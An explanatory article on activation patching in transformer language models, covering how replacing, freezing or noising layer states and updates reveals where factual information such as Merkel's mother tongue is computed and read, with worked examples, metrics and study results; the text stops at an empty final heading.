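# Replacing Transformer Layer Outputs with Cached Activations: What the Tests Show About Where Information Is Computed

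## What is a layer's output, and what does replacing it with a stored value test?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that each adjust the numbers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. In a layer-replacement test, researchers overwrite the output of one or more layers with numbers saved earlier, let the model finish, and check whether the answer stays the same. The aim is to find out which layers a result depends on. This is useful to people who want to understand or edit what a model has learned, and to engineers who want to skip layers that contribute nothing.

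### From prompt to answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose correct completion is "German". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model that completes it correctly must draw the word from its weights (the numbers fixed in training) at some point in its computation.

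The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the seven words is one token, so that "Merkel" has position 6 and "is" has position 7. For each token the model looks up a vector, called the embedding. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then changes the vector at each position, and the resulting vector is that position's state after that layer.

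Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to what is already there. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^{0}$ for the embedding. Then

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ from the feed-forward part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part. In some models the two parts also work side by side instead of one after the other, which changes nothing below.) The sum $a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$ is the layer's update. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure a layer's contribution in just this way, as the state after the layer minus the state before it.

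Each layer adds an update to the state, so the state after layer 10 is the embedding plus ten updates. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because layers exchange information through it but it does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

The phrase "a layer's output" can therefore mean either the state, as Hochman and colleagues use it, or the update, which Csordás and colleagues call the layer's contribution. The choice determines how much a replacement changes. Overwriting the state after layer 10 replaces all eleven terms of the sum at that position, including the updates from layers 1 to 9, whereas overwriting layer 10's update replaces only one term.

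### How "Merkel" reaches "is"

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Any information about Merkel that affects the word after "is" must therefore travel through attention.

An attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the states by learned matrices to get three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the receiving position $i$ with the key of every position $j$ it may look at, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

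$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the key vector, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the query at "is" matches the key at "Merkel" well, the weights might be 0.7 for "Merkel", 0.2 for "tongue" and 0.1 for everything else combined, and the result would be mostly the value vector at "Merkel". A final matrix converts this sum into a vector that the head can add to the state at "is". The keys therefore help determine which positions a head reads from, while the values determine what information it gets from them. Software that generates longer texts keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for each new word.

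The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which makes the model decoder-only. The state at "Angela" therefore cannot contain information from "Merkel", and position 6, "Merkel", is the first whose state can combine the two names. That state can also reflect that the sentence asks for a mother tongue, because those words come earlier. If the sentence were "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the states at the name positions could not reflect the question.

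After the last layer, the model converts only the final state at "is" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "German" has the highest probability, it becomes the answer.

A researcher could replace the last layer's update at "Merkel" with anything without changing the answer, and no experiment is needed to show this. Attention in layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from the states after layer $\ell - 1$. In a model with 32 layers, layer 32 therefore uses Merkel's state after layer 31. The prediction comes from the state at "is", so nothing uses what layer 32 adds at "Merkel". Experiments can test how far down the stack the same holds.

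### Storing a value and putting it back

Software can save any of these vectors while a model runs. A vector saved for insertion into a later run is called a cached activation. The run that supplies it is the source run, and the run that receives it is the test run. The test run proceeds as usual until the model reaches the chosen place, where the software replaces the computed vector with the saved one. The model then continues with the saved vector. This method is called activation patching, or patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

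A patch at "Merkel" after layer 10 can change the state at "Merkel" from that point on, and the state at "is" from layer 11 on, when attention next reads from position 6. It doesn't change the other positions in layers 1 to 10, or "The mother tongue of Angela" in any layer. If the state at "is" already contains the information needed for the answer by layer 10, the patch comes too late to affect the answer.

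The saved vector can come from a different prompt. Hochman and colleagues pair the Merkel prompt with "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", to which the answer is "English". This is a counterfactual prompt, which has the same form and number of tokens but one element changed. The vector can also come from an earlier layer of the same run. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes the most general form of the operation, in which the saved vector can be mathematically transformed and inserted at another position, in another layer or even in another model. Layer-replacement tests mostly use a much simpler case, in which the vector is inserted unchanged at the same position in the same model.

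Replacing a model's internal values with stored ones came out of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics which measures how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, which lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They gave a model "The nurse said that", changed "nurse" to "man", and recorded a neuron's value on the changed sentence. They then put that value into a run on the original sentence and measured how much the odds of "he" against "she" changed. A model can process the same sentence repeatedly, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing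 Factual Associations in GPT*, extended the idea to the whole network and called it causal tracing. They ran a factual prompt normally, ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, and then repeated the noisy run with the hidden state at one position and layer restored to its clean value. The resulting gain in the probability of the right answer is that state's indirect effect, and computing it for every position and layer gives a grid.

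### What follows if the answer survives

In a test on the Merkel prompt, we replace one layer's output at the name with a value that lacks the relevant information, such as the corresponding output from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", the original output was not necessary for that answer on this prompt. If the answer changes, something in the original output was necessary. Every layer-replacement test relies on this reasoning.

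If replacing a layer's output changes the model's answer, the original output contained something the answer depends on, but not necessarily the answer itself. Suppose that researchers overwrite the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" with those of "Bill Gates". The model is now processing the Gates prompt, so its answer changes from "German" to "English". The Merkel embeddings contain the identity of the name, which later layers need to produce "German", but nobody would conclude that they contain the word "German". The same caution applies at layer 5 or layer 12, where it is much easier to forget.

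The inference also covers only what differs between the two prompts. Merkel and Gates are both people, and the answer to both prompts is a language. A layer that only determined that the answer should be a language would compute the same result in both runs, so exchanging that result would have no effect, and the layer would appear to do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", where patching cannot find what establishes that the answer is a country. Finding the layers that process the question would require changing the question and keeping the name, as in "The birth year of Angela Merkel is".

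"Not needed" means not needed while everything else stays the same. If two layers each add enough to produce "German", the model will still answer "German" when a researcher overwrites one of them, but not when the researcher overwrites both. Finding that each layer is not needed therefore does not show that the group is not needed.

Patching can also run the other way, with a value from the Merkel run inserted into the Gates run. If "English" then changes to "German", the inserted value was sufficient, given the rest of that run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. When the answer requires two values together, removing either one breaks it, so both appear necessary, but inserting only one does not restore it. When either value is enough by itself, inserting one restores the answer, even though removing just one has no visible effect.

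The output of a patched run often lies somewhere between those of the two original runs. A test based only on the most probable word will count "German" as having survived even if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, as long as no other word overtakes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that an inserted value may be incompatible with its new surroundings, in which case a failure is weak evidence about what the value contained. It recommends checking that several interventions agree, and testing on prompts that were not used to find the effect.

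### Three meanings of depth

The question "At what depth does the model compute that Merkel's mother tongue is German?" could mean at least three things.

The question could be which layers *produce* the information, meaning that their updates put "German" into some state. Several layers may well do this. Hochman and colleagues allow for a layer that draws the attribute out of the weights, a layer that prepares the state so that a later one can do so, and a layer that converts the attribute into a form the model can decode.

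It could mean the first layer at which Merkel's state is *sufficient* for the answer. Researchers test this by freezing the position's state at layer $k$, so that all higher layers receive that same state. The lowest $k$ that preserves the answer "German" is the sufficient layer.

It could also mean the last layer at which other positions *read* the necessary information from "Merkel". Geva and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, separating where information is located from where it propagates. They also treat enriching the subject's state and extracting the attribute from it as separate stages.

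Two hypothetical models, each with 32 layers, show how much these can differ. In model A, layers 4, 6 and 9 all add information about the German language at "Merkel", though layers 4 and 6 already add enough. A head in layer 18 copies this information to "is". In model B, the first three layers only combine the two names into a state that identifies the politician. A head in layer 18 copies that identity to "is", where the feed-forward part of layer 22 adds "German".

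| | Layers that produce "German" | Sufficient layer at "Merkel" | Last layer that reads from "Merkel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 6 and 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Model B | 22 | 3 | 18 |

In Model B, freezing "Merkel" at layer 3 leaves the answer intact, even though the model doesn't work out the mother tongue until 19 layers later, at a different word. The state at layer 3 was sufficient for the later layers to recall the mother tongue and reach the answer, so an intact answer doesn't show that the recall had already happened.

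Swapping also fails to distinguish the two models. If researchers insert the Gates states at the name positions after layer 17, the head in layer 18 reads them, and both models output "English". If they insert the states after layer 18, both output "German". The test correctly locates the handover at layer 18, but it doesn't show whether the recall happens before the handover, as in model A, or after it, as in model B.

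The readings also give different counts of unnecessary updates at "Merkel". Based on the last read, the updates from layer 18 upward, 15 of the 32, contribute nothing to this answer. Based on the sufficient layer, model A could do without 26 updates and model B without 29, but only if someone intervenes and passes the frozen state to the layers above. In an ordinary run, layer 18 reads the state after layer 17, which includes everything added since the sufficient layer.

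## Which replacements are possible, and what does each one show?

Setting up a replacement requires four decisions: whether to overwrite the state or only the update, which positions to change, which layers to change, and what to insert. Two experiments that differ in just one of these can support quite different conclusions.

Let $h_i^k$ be the state of position $i$ after layer $k$ when the model reads the test prompt undisturbed, $s_i^k$ the state at the same place in the source run, and $\tilde h_i^k$ the state in the test run after the intervention. The main replacements are then:

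| Replacement | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| State swap | $\tilde h_i^k = s_i^k$ | Whether later layers still use whatever differs between the two prompts at position $i$ |
| Update swap | $\tilde h_i^k = \tilde h_i^{k-1} + (s_i^k - s_i^{k-1})$ | Whether layer $k$'s own addition carries that difference |
| Identity skip | $\tilde h_i^k = \tilde h_i^{k-1}$ | Whether the answer needs anything that layer $k$ adds |
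| Freezing | $\tilde h_i^{\ell} = h_i^k$ for all $\ell > k$ | Whether position $i$ needs processing above layer $k$ |
| Average | $\tilde h_i^k = \bar h^k$ | Whether later layers need anything specific to this word and prompt |
| Noise | $\tilde h_i^k = \lVert h_i^k \rVert \, r / \lVert r \rVert$ | Whether later layers need any content from position $i$ |

In the last two rows, $\bar h^k$ is the mean state after layer $k$ over many prompts and positions, and $r$ is a random vector rescaled to the length of the state it replaces. "Inserting nothing" could mean setting the update to zero, which is an identity skip and keeps everything the lower layers added, or setting the whole state to zero, which erases all of that. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, zeros take a model outside the range of values it normally works with. Freezing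 is the same as an identity skip of every layer above $k$ at that position.

The same formula can also be applied to very different sets of positions. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer at every position at once. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, freeze every position except the last. Hochman and colleagues freeze only the name.

### Replacing the state at every position

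If a researcher overwrites the state after layer $k$ at every position, so that $\tilde h_j^k = s_j^k$ for all $j$, the result is certain before anyone runs the experiment. It therefore isn't evidence about what the model has computed by layer $k$.

Layer $k+1$ computes its output at position $i$ from the states at positions 1 to $i$ and from its fixed weights. Call this function $F^{k+1}$. Then

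$$\tilde h_i^{k+1} = F^{k+1}(\tilde h_1^k, \dots, \tilde h_i^k) = F^{k+1}(s_1^k, \dots, s_i^k) = s_i^{k+1}$$

for every position $i$. The states after layer $k+1$ therefore match the source run everywhere, and the same step applies to layer $k+2$ and so on up to the last layer. The model makes its prediction from the final state at the last position, which is now the source run's, so the output is identical to the source run's output. Nothing in this argument depends on what layers 1 to $k$ did in the test run. They could have computed anything. Replacing every state after layer 3 is no more informative about layers 1 to 3 than deleting the prompt and typing in the other one.

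Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this by the same induction in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They also transplanted states between tasks and found no difference between the output distributions at any layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call such a set of positions a complete cut in *Whose Effect Is It?*, because every path from the prompt to the answer passes through it. The two prompts must have the same length and their positions must line up. The guarantee covers only the next token, because each token the model generates then passes through layers 1 to $k$, where it reads keys and values left over from the test prompt.

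The final state at the last position is a complete cut by itself, so replacing it must have the same effect as exchanging the whole prompt. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that replaces the last position's state in a request for the weather in Tokyo with the corresponding state from a greeting. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect over five requests rose from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, the last layer, with no peak in between. A curve that climbs to the whole-prompt effect doesn't locate the decision to call a tool, since each replaced state also includes whatever earlier layers had added, as the paper points out.

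Complete success at every layer can also result from a bug. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching states from a correct run into an incorrect one appeared to restore the right answer fully, or more than fully, at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B. This happened because of a mismatch in how the software numbered the layers, so the inserted states contained nearly final information at every layer.

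A test that patches states becomes informative when it leaves some positions unpatched. Tanyel and Ayvaz use two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone after an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because later layers still use the other word from the original review. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), patching the states of the description, state and question tokens restored practically nothing at any layer, while patching markers, names and descriptions together restored at least 86% of the effect at every layer. The 86% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the patched set is close to a complete cut, which would score 100% at every layer by construction.

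### A network with one position and two layers

An example with single numbers illustrates the difference between replacing a state and replacing an update. In a network with one position, layer 1 adds twice its input to the state, and layer 2 adds its input once. An input of 1 becomes $1 + 2 = 3$ after layer 1 and $3 + 3 = 6$ after layer 2. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 12.

| Run | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
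|---|---|---|
| Input 1, undisturbed | 3 | 6 |
| Input 2, undisturbed | 6 | 12 |
| Input 1 with the second run's state after layer 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Input 1 with the second run's layer-1 update, which is 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Input 1 with an identity skip of layer 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only one position, everything after layer 1 depends only on the state at that point, so the state swap reproduces the second run's 12. This would happen even if layer 1 were broken in the test run and returned 500. The update swap gives 10 because the original input of 1 is still part of the sum. Exchanging the inputs changes the result by 6, of which 4 comes from layer 1's update and 2 from the input itself.

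Now suppose that layer 1 added nothing to any input. The undisturbed results would be 2 and 4. A state swap after layer 1 would still turn 2 into 4, which is the full effect. An update swap would replace a zero with a zero and change nothing, so only the update swap shows that the layer adds nothing.

The identity skip lowers the result from 6 to 2. Half of this loss is layer 1's missing update. The other half arises because layer 2 receives 1 instead of 3 and so adds 2 less. To separate these two effects, Csordás and colleagues also run a version in which they subtract a layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the change on to the layers after it. This shows which later layers use that update directly.

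In a real model, replacing the state can give a different result from replacing the updates. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares the two on a scale where a patch that only disrupts the computation scores zero on average. Replacing the state after layer 42 scored 0.425. Replacing all fourteen attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 36 through 42 scored 0.025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The updates from those seven layers could not produce the effect without the source run's state from before layer 36. Someone who had tested only the state after layer 42 might have concluded that the layers just below it produced the effect.

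Researchers can also replace part of a state's vector, such as its component along a direction chosen by a training procedure. On the movie reviews, replacing the component along one learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding the training procedure for larger effects. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence unless it is reported with the effect of the whole state.

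### Freezing and swapping

Freezing and swapping are different tests, but they are easy to confuse because both overwrite states at an earlier word and check whether the answer stays the same. We can show the difference by adding a second position and two more layers to the small network. The first position holds the name, whose input is 1. Layers 1 and 2 work as before, and layers 3 and 4 add nothing at that position. A head in layer 4 reads the name's state after layer 3 and copies it to the last position, where it becomes the answer. The answer is 6 for this name and 12 for the name with input 2.

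| Intervention after | Answer when frozen | Answer when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Layer 4 | 6 | 6 |

Freezing at layer 1 changes the answer because layer 2 still has to process the name. Freezing at layer 2 or later doesn't change the answer, since the state is complete and stays available until the head reads it. Swapping changes the answer up to layer 3, because the head hasn't read the name yet and will read the swapped state instead. Freezing therefore tests whether a position needs further processing, and swapping tests whether anything still reads it. After layers 2 and 3, the name is fully processed but the head hasn't read it. From the swap results alone, a researcher might think that the model was still processing the name at layer 3, and from the freezing results alone, that the model no longer used it after layer 2.

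Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran both tests on questions about capital cities and found the same order, with freezing becoming harmless several layers before swapping did. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), patching an input day stops having an effect after layers 15 to 17, which likewise suggests that a head has just copied the day elsewhere.

A failed freezing test is harder to interpret than a failed swap because freezing forces a head to read a state from a much lower layer than usual. That state might contain the information in a form that the head's key and value matrices don't pick up.

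### What to insert, and over how many layers

A swap can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so the prompt pair determines what the researcher can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of counterfactual for multiple-choice questions. One changes which content is correct, so a patch can locate where the model selects an answer, and the other changes which letter is correct, so the same patch can locate where it selects the answer's label.

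Noise also removes the information that the two prompts share. If the answer survives random states at a position, later layers don't need any information from that position to produce it. A failure is weaker evidence that they do need it, because random vectors may disrupt a computation that never used the missing information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz limit this problem by keeping each vector's original length. In one variant they draw random numbers, and in another they shuffle the entries of the real state.

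Noise can also be added at the input, to the subject's embeddings, as in the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with substituting a similar subject. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak for factual recall at the feed-forward parts around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with a substituted subject. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

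Their explanation is that noise disrupts more than the information it is supposed to remove. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". A group of attention heads at the last position copies the right name, and on clean sentences these heads put an average weight of 0.58 on it. Exchanging the names kept this pattern, with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the signals that normally steer these heads then recovered the full effect in the exchanged sentences but only about half of it in the noisy ones. These are old, small models, but the problem is not specific to them. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend using activations from altered prompts rather than noise, averages or zeros.

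At the other extreme, the test prompt can be unrelated to the source. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took the last state from "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it into a generic prompt asking the model to talk about something. If the model continues with "New York City", the single state must have contained information about several upcoming words. If it doesn't, the information may still be there but be hard to use in that context. *Future Lens* tested this by training a prompt to draw the information out. With the trained prompt, the model predicted later words more accurately than with any of the generic prompts, exceeding 48% accuracy at some layers of GPT-J.

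*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that a whole state can carry several properties at once, including how far the computation has got. One remedy is to predict an answer that neither prompt would produce on its own. If the inserted state carries an entity and the test run supplies an operation, the predicted answer is that operation applied to that entity. A patch that only copies the source run's finished answer can't produce that answer.

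Hochman and colleagues combine several replacements to test whether a chosen set of layers is enough. To test layers 4 and 8, they give layer 4 the name's original embedding and give layer 8 the output of layer 4. The layers in between receive states from the Gates prompt. In general, for chosen layers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_m$, the input to each layer at the name is

$$\text{input}^{\ell} = \begin{cases} h^{0} & \ell = \alpha_1 \\ \tilde h^{\alpha_{j-1}} & \ell = \alpha_j,\ j > 1 \\ s^{\ell-1} & \text{for any other } \ell < \alpha_m \end{cases}$$

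The third line matters because later tokens can attend to the name at any layer. If the bypassed layers kept their Merkel states, an attention head might get the answer from one of them, and the result would be wrongly attributed to the chosen layers.

Replacing several neighbouring layers together measures the effect of the whole block, so a peak plotted at the block's middle layer doesn't show that this layer is special. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, then patched the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The windows gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. The layers in a window may work together, or the patch may keep corrupted information from getting in between them.

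### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Restoring an answer with clean values tests whether those values are sufficient, and breaking it with altered values tests whether the original values are necessary. Researchers usually call the first test denoising and the second noising, even when no noise is involved.

By the proof about whole-layer replacement, replacing the states at some positions in a single layer gives the same output as replacing those at all the other positions in the opposite direction. For example, inserting the Gates states at both name positions after layer 10 of the Merkel run leaves Gates states at the name positions and Merkel states everywhere else. Inserting the Merkel states everywhere except the name positions after layer 10 of the Gates run produces exactly the same states, so the output must be the same. A set of positions is therefore necessary exactly when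 all the other positions together are insufficient.

In this prompt, the four words before the name have the same states in both runs, because they can't draw on anything that comes later. The only other position besides the name is the last word, "is". Replacing the name's state in the Merkel run therefore leaves the answer as "German" exactly when putting the Merkel state at "is" into the Gates run would produce "German". For this pair of prompts, testing whether the model has finished reading the name is the same as testing whether the state at "is" already contains enough information to produce the answer.

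*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows information moving from one position to another in a type of model that fills in masked words. The experiment hides an influential word, then restores states either at that word or at the gap the model has to fill. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring states at the word recovered 92.2% of its influence at about 6% of the model's depth, while restoring them at the gap recovered 16.6%. At 75% of the depth, restoring states at the gap recovered nearly all of the influence, and restoring them at the word recovered much less.

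When components are in different layers, the two directions can identify quite different sets of them. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Breaking the head, the neuron or either word's embedding destroys the answer, so the necessity test finds all four. The sufficiency test finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron's output succeeds because that output already reflects the information the head copied.

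If such a patch doesn't change the output, the relevant information may still be in the patched activation. In the Nobel example, restoring the head has no effect, although the head's output contains exactly the information about "Nobel" that the model needs. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that presents patching to non-experts, therefore goes too far when it says that the information was elsewhere.

A value can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports this for hypernymy, the relation of a general term to a more specific one, such as "animal" to "dog". Inserting the relevant features made the models more likely to recognise the relation, but removing them did little damage, which the paper attributes to many features carrying the same information. Later layers may also compensate for a removed part (self-repair).

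### How to measure the change

The simplest measure is whether the most probable word stays the same. It matches what a user would notice, but it makes a gradual change look like a jump. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures of one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower. The right answer's rank jumps around layer 15, when the answer passes the last words ranked above it, and its probability jumps around layer 17. The underlying scores rise only modestly at that point. The layer where the fact seems to appear could therefore depend on which measure is used.

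Probability has this problem because it depends on the logits, the model's raw scores for each word, through an exponential. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to one logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They and Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, usually rescaled:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{altered}}}, \qquad M = \text{logit}(\text{German}) - \text{logit}(\text{English})$$

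An $R$ of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean run's preference. For answers of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) replaces each logit with the sum of the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so that $R$ reflects all of a number such as 125 rather than only its first token. $R$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and it becomes unstable if the two unpatched runs barely differ. In *reward-lens*, by contrast, 1 means that the patch completely removed the model's preference.

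The logit difference can also mislead, by making a patch that damages the model look like a partial restoration. Suppose the Merkel run gives "German" a probability of 0.90 and "English" 0.02, the Gates run gives the reverse, and a patch from the Merkel run into the Gates run damages the model so badly that both words end up at 0.10. The differences in log probability, which equal the differences in logits, are 3.81 for the Merkel run, −3.81 for the Gates run and 0 for the patched run. This gives $R = 0.5$, as if the patch had restored half of the answer, although the probability of "German" has risen by only 0.08 out of a possible 0.88, or 9%.

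Measuring each answer's log probability separately can reveal effects that the difference between them would hide. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the right answer was either "short" or "long", and patching raised its log probability at almost the same pace in both cases. When the right answer was "long", though, the model needed additional computation in late layers to lower the probability of "short".

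Measuring effects by probability can miss harmful components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's altered runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two known harmful heads scored −0.022 and so was not detected, though both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference. The choice of measure can also change how an effect is divided between words. In the tests of factual recall with substituted subjects, the last word of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle words by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

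Both measures look only at one or two chosen words. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the clean run's distribution with another over the whole vocabulary:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

This measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a broken model can't be mistaken for a half-restored one. But it also counts probability changes among words unrelated to the question. Csordás and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities because they found the plots clearer. Changes to words with small probabilities hardly affect that distance.

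Controls help with all of these. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also patching unrelated states, to see how much change any patch would cause. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes the most basic check, that running the patching software without patching anything reproduces the original probability exactly. The baseline matters too. *Gathered, Not Admitted* counts how often a patch produces one particular predicted answer. If a patch reduced the model to guessing, the model would sometimes give that answer by chance, and comparison with the unpatched run would make chance alone look like an effect of 0.25. This produced six confident false positives in one of the paper's runs.

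## By which layer has a model read what it needs from the earlier words?

The model predicts the next token from the current position. Once that position has read everything it needs from the earlier words, changing those words' states can no longer affect the answer. Researchers can look for this point by disturbing the earlier states from layer $k$ upward and raising $k$ until the answer stays the same. The broadest experiments of this kind, from 2024, used models that are now old, but later studies ran related tests on newer ones.

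### Disturbing every earlier position

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested four models, each with 32 layers and six or seven billion parameters. They used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B for the text tasks. All three did badly at arithmetic, so the researchers used Llemma-7B, which has extra training in mathematics, for that part. Before each token prediction, they disturbed the states at every position except the current one. In one version they froze these states at layer $k$. In two others they replaced the states after layer $k$ with either random numbers or shuffled entries.

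The simplest task was 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", each preceded by a worked example so that the model would reply with only the name. The arithmetic task was to add and subtract single-digit numbers, in 110 problems with two terms and 1,210 with three. For SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model had to answer 1,000 questions, each about a paragraph, by quoting part of that paragraph. For CNN/Daily Mail, it had to summarize 100 news articles.

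The table gives the approximate layer from which each disturbance left the score at its normal level.

| Task and model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three text models | 15 | 20–25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | 29 |
| SQuAD, Llama2 | 20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | never |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | never |

On the capitals task, accuracy usually stayed near chance up to a certain layer and then rose steeply. That layer ranged from 8 (freezing Llama2) to 25 (shuffling Yi's states). On arithmetic with noise, accuracy rose more steadily. An average over many questions can't show whether each question has its own sharp threshold or whether every answer becomes gradually more reliable. Sums with two and three terms gave similar curves, although Llemma normally solves about 80% of the shorter ones and only about 50% of the longer ones. The difficulty of the sum therefore made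 little difference to the layer at which freezing became harmless.

The freezing column doesn't show when a model has finished reading the earlier words, because freezing leaves them readable. The noise column gives an upper limit on the last layer where the model needs to read them. The actual layer may be earlier, because noise can also break an answer by disrupting the computation.

The extreme case is Mistral on SQuAD, where freezing lowered the score unless it affected only the last two layers, and noise lowered it at every layer. All three text models have 32 layers and are nearly the same size, so neither depth nor size explains why Mistral differs so much from Llama2. The task also matters. SQuAD answers can be several tokens long, and the disturbance then also affects the tokens the model has just produced. On summaries, Llama2 did as well as usual or slightly better with the earlier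 positions frozen from about layer 20, and Mistral came close to its normal score. Noise clearly lowered both models' scores.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the score, because the model's answers can still change. Llama2 scored slightly above its normal level on SQuAD in some of these tests, so some of its answers must have changed. The average could also stay the same while answers changed, if as many got worse as got better.

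### Exchanging Italy for France

For the questions about capitals, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the states at "Italy" with the states at "France" from another question, at the same layer. They used pairs of country names with the same number of tokens. The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris" when they did this in the lower layers, but remained "Rome" in roughly the top third of each model. The transition was clear in every model.

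In a model with 32 layers, the top third begins at about layer 22, whereas freezing became harmless at about layer 15. Suppose researchers intervene after layer 18. If they freeze the earlier positions, the model still answers "Rome", so the state at "Italy" needs no more processing. If they insert the France state instead, the model answers "Paris", so something above layer 18 still reads that position. For about six layers, the country's state is already sufficient, but the model has not finished reading what it needs from it.

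The interval probably exists because reading depends on both positions, and the current position must first represent which information is needed. A well-known country name may need only a few layers of processing, while the current position needs more layers to form a query that matches it.

This interval is uncertain for two reasons. First, the freezing test covered all earlier positions at once, so some of the country's information may have reached the question mark or another later token before the freeze. Second, the swap shows that a later position still reads "Italy", but this could be the current position or a token in between that passes the information on.

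Swapping and noise give similar thresholds on this task, around layers 20 to 25. The noise threshold is therefore less likely to reflect only damage from the noise, since a hidden state for France is normal in a question about capitals.

### Cutting attention instead of replacing states

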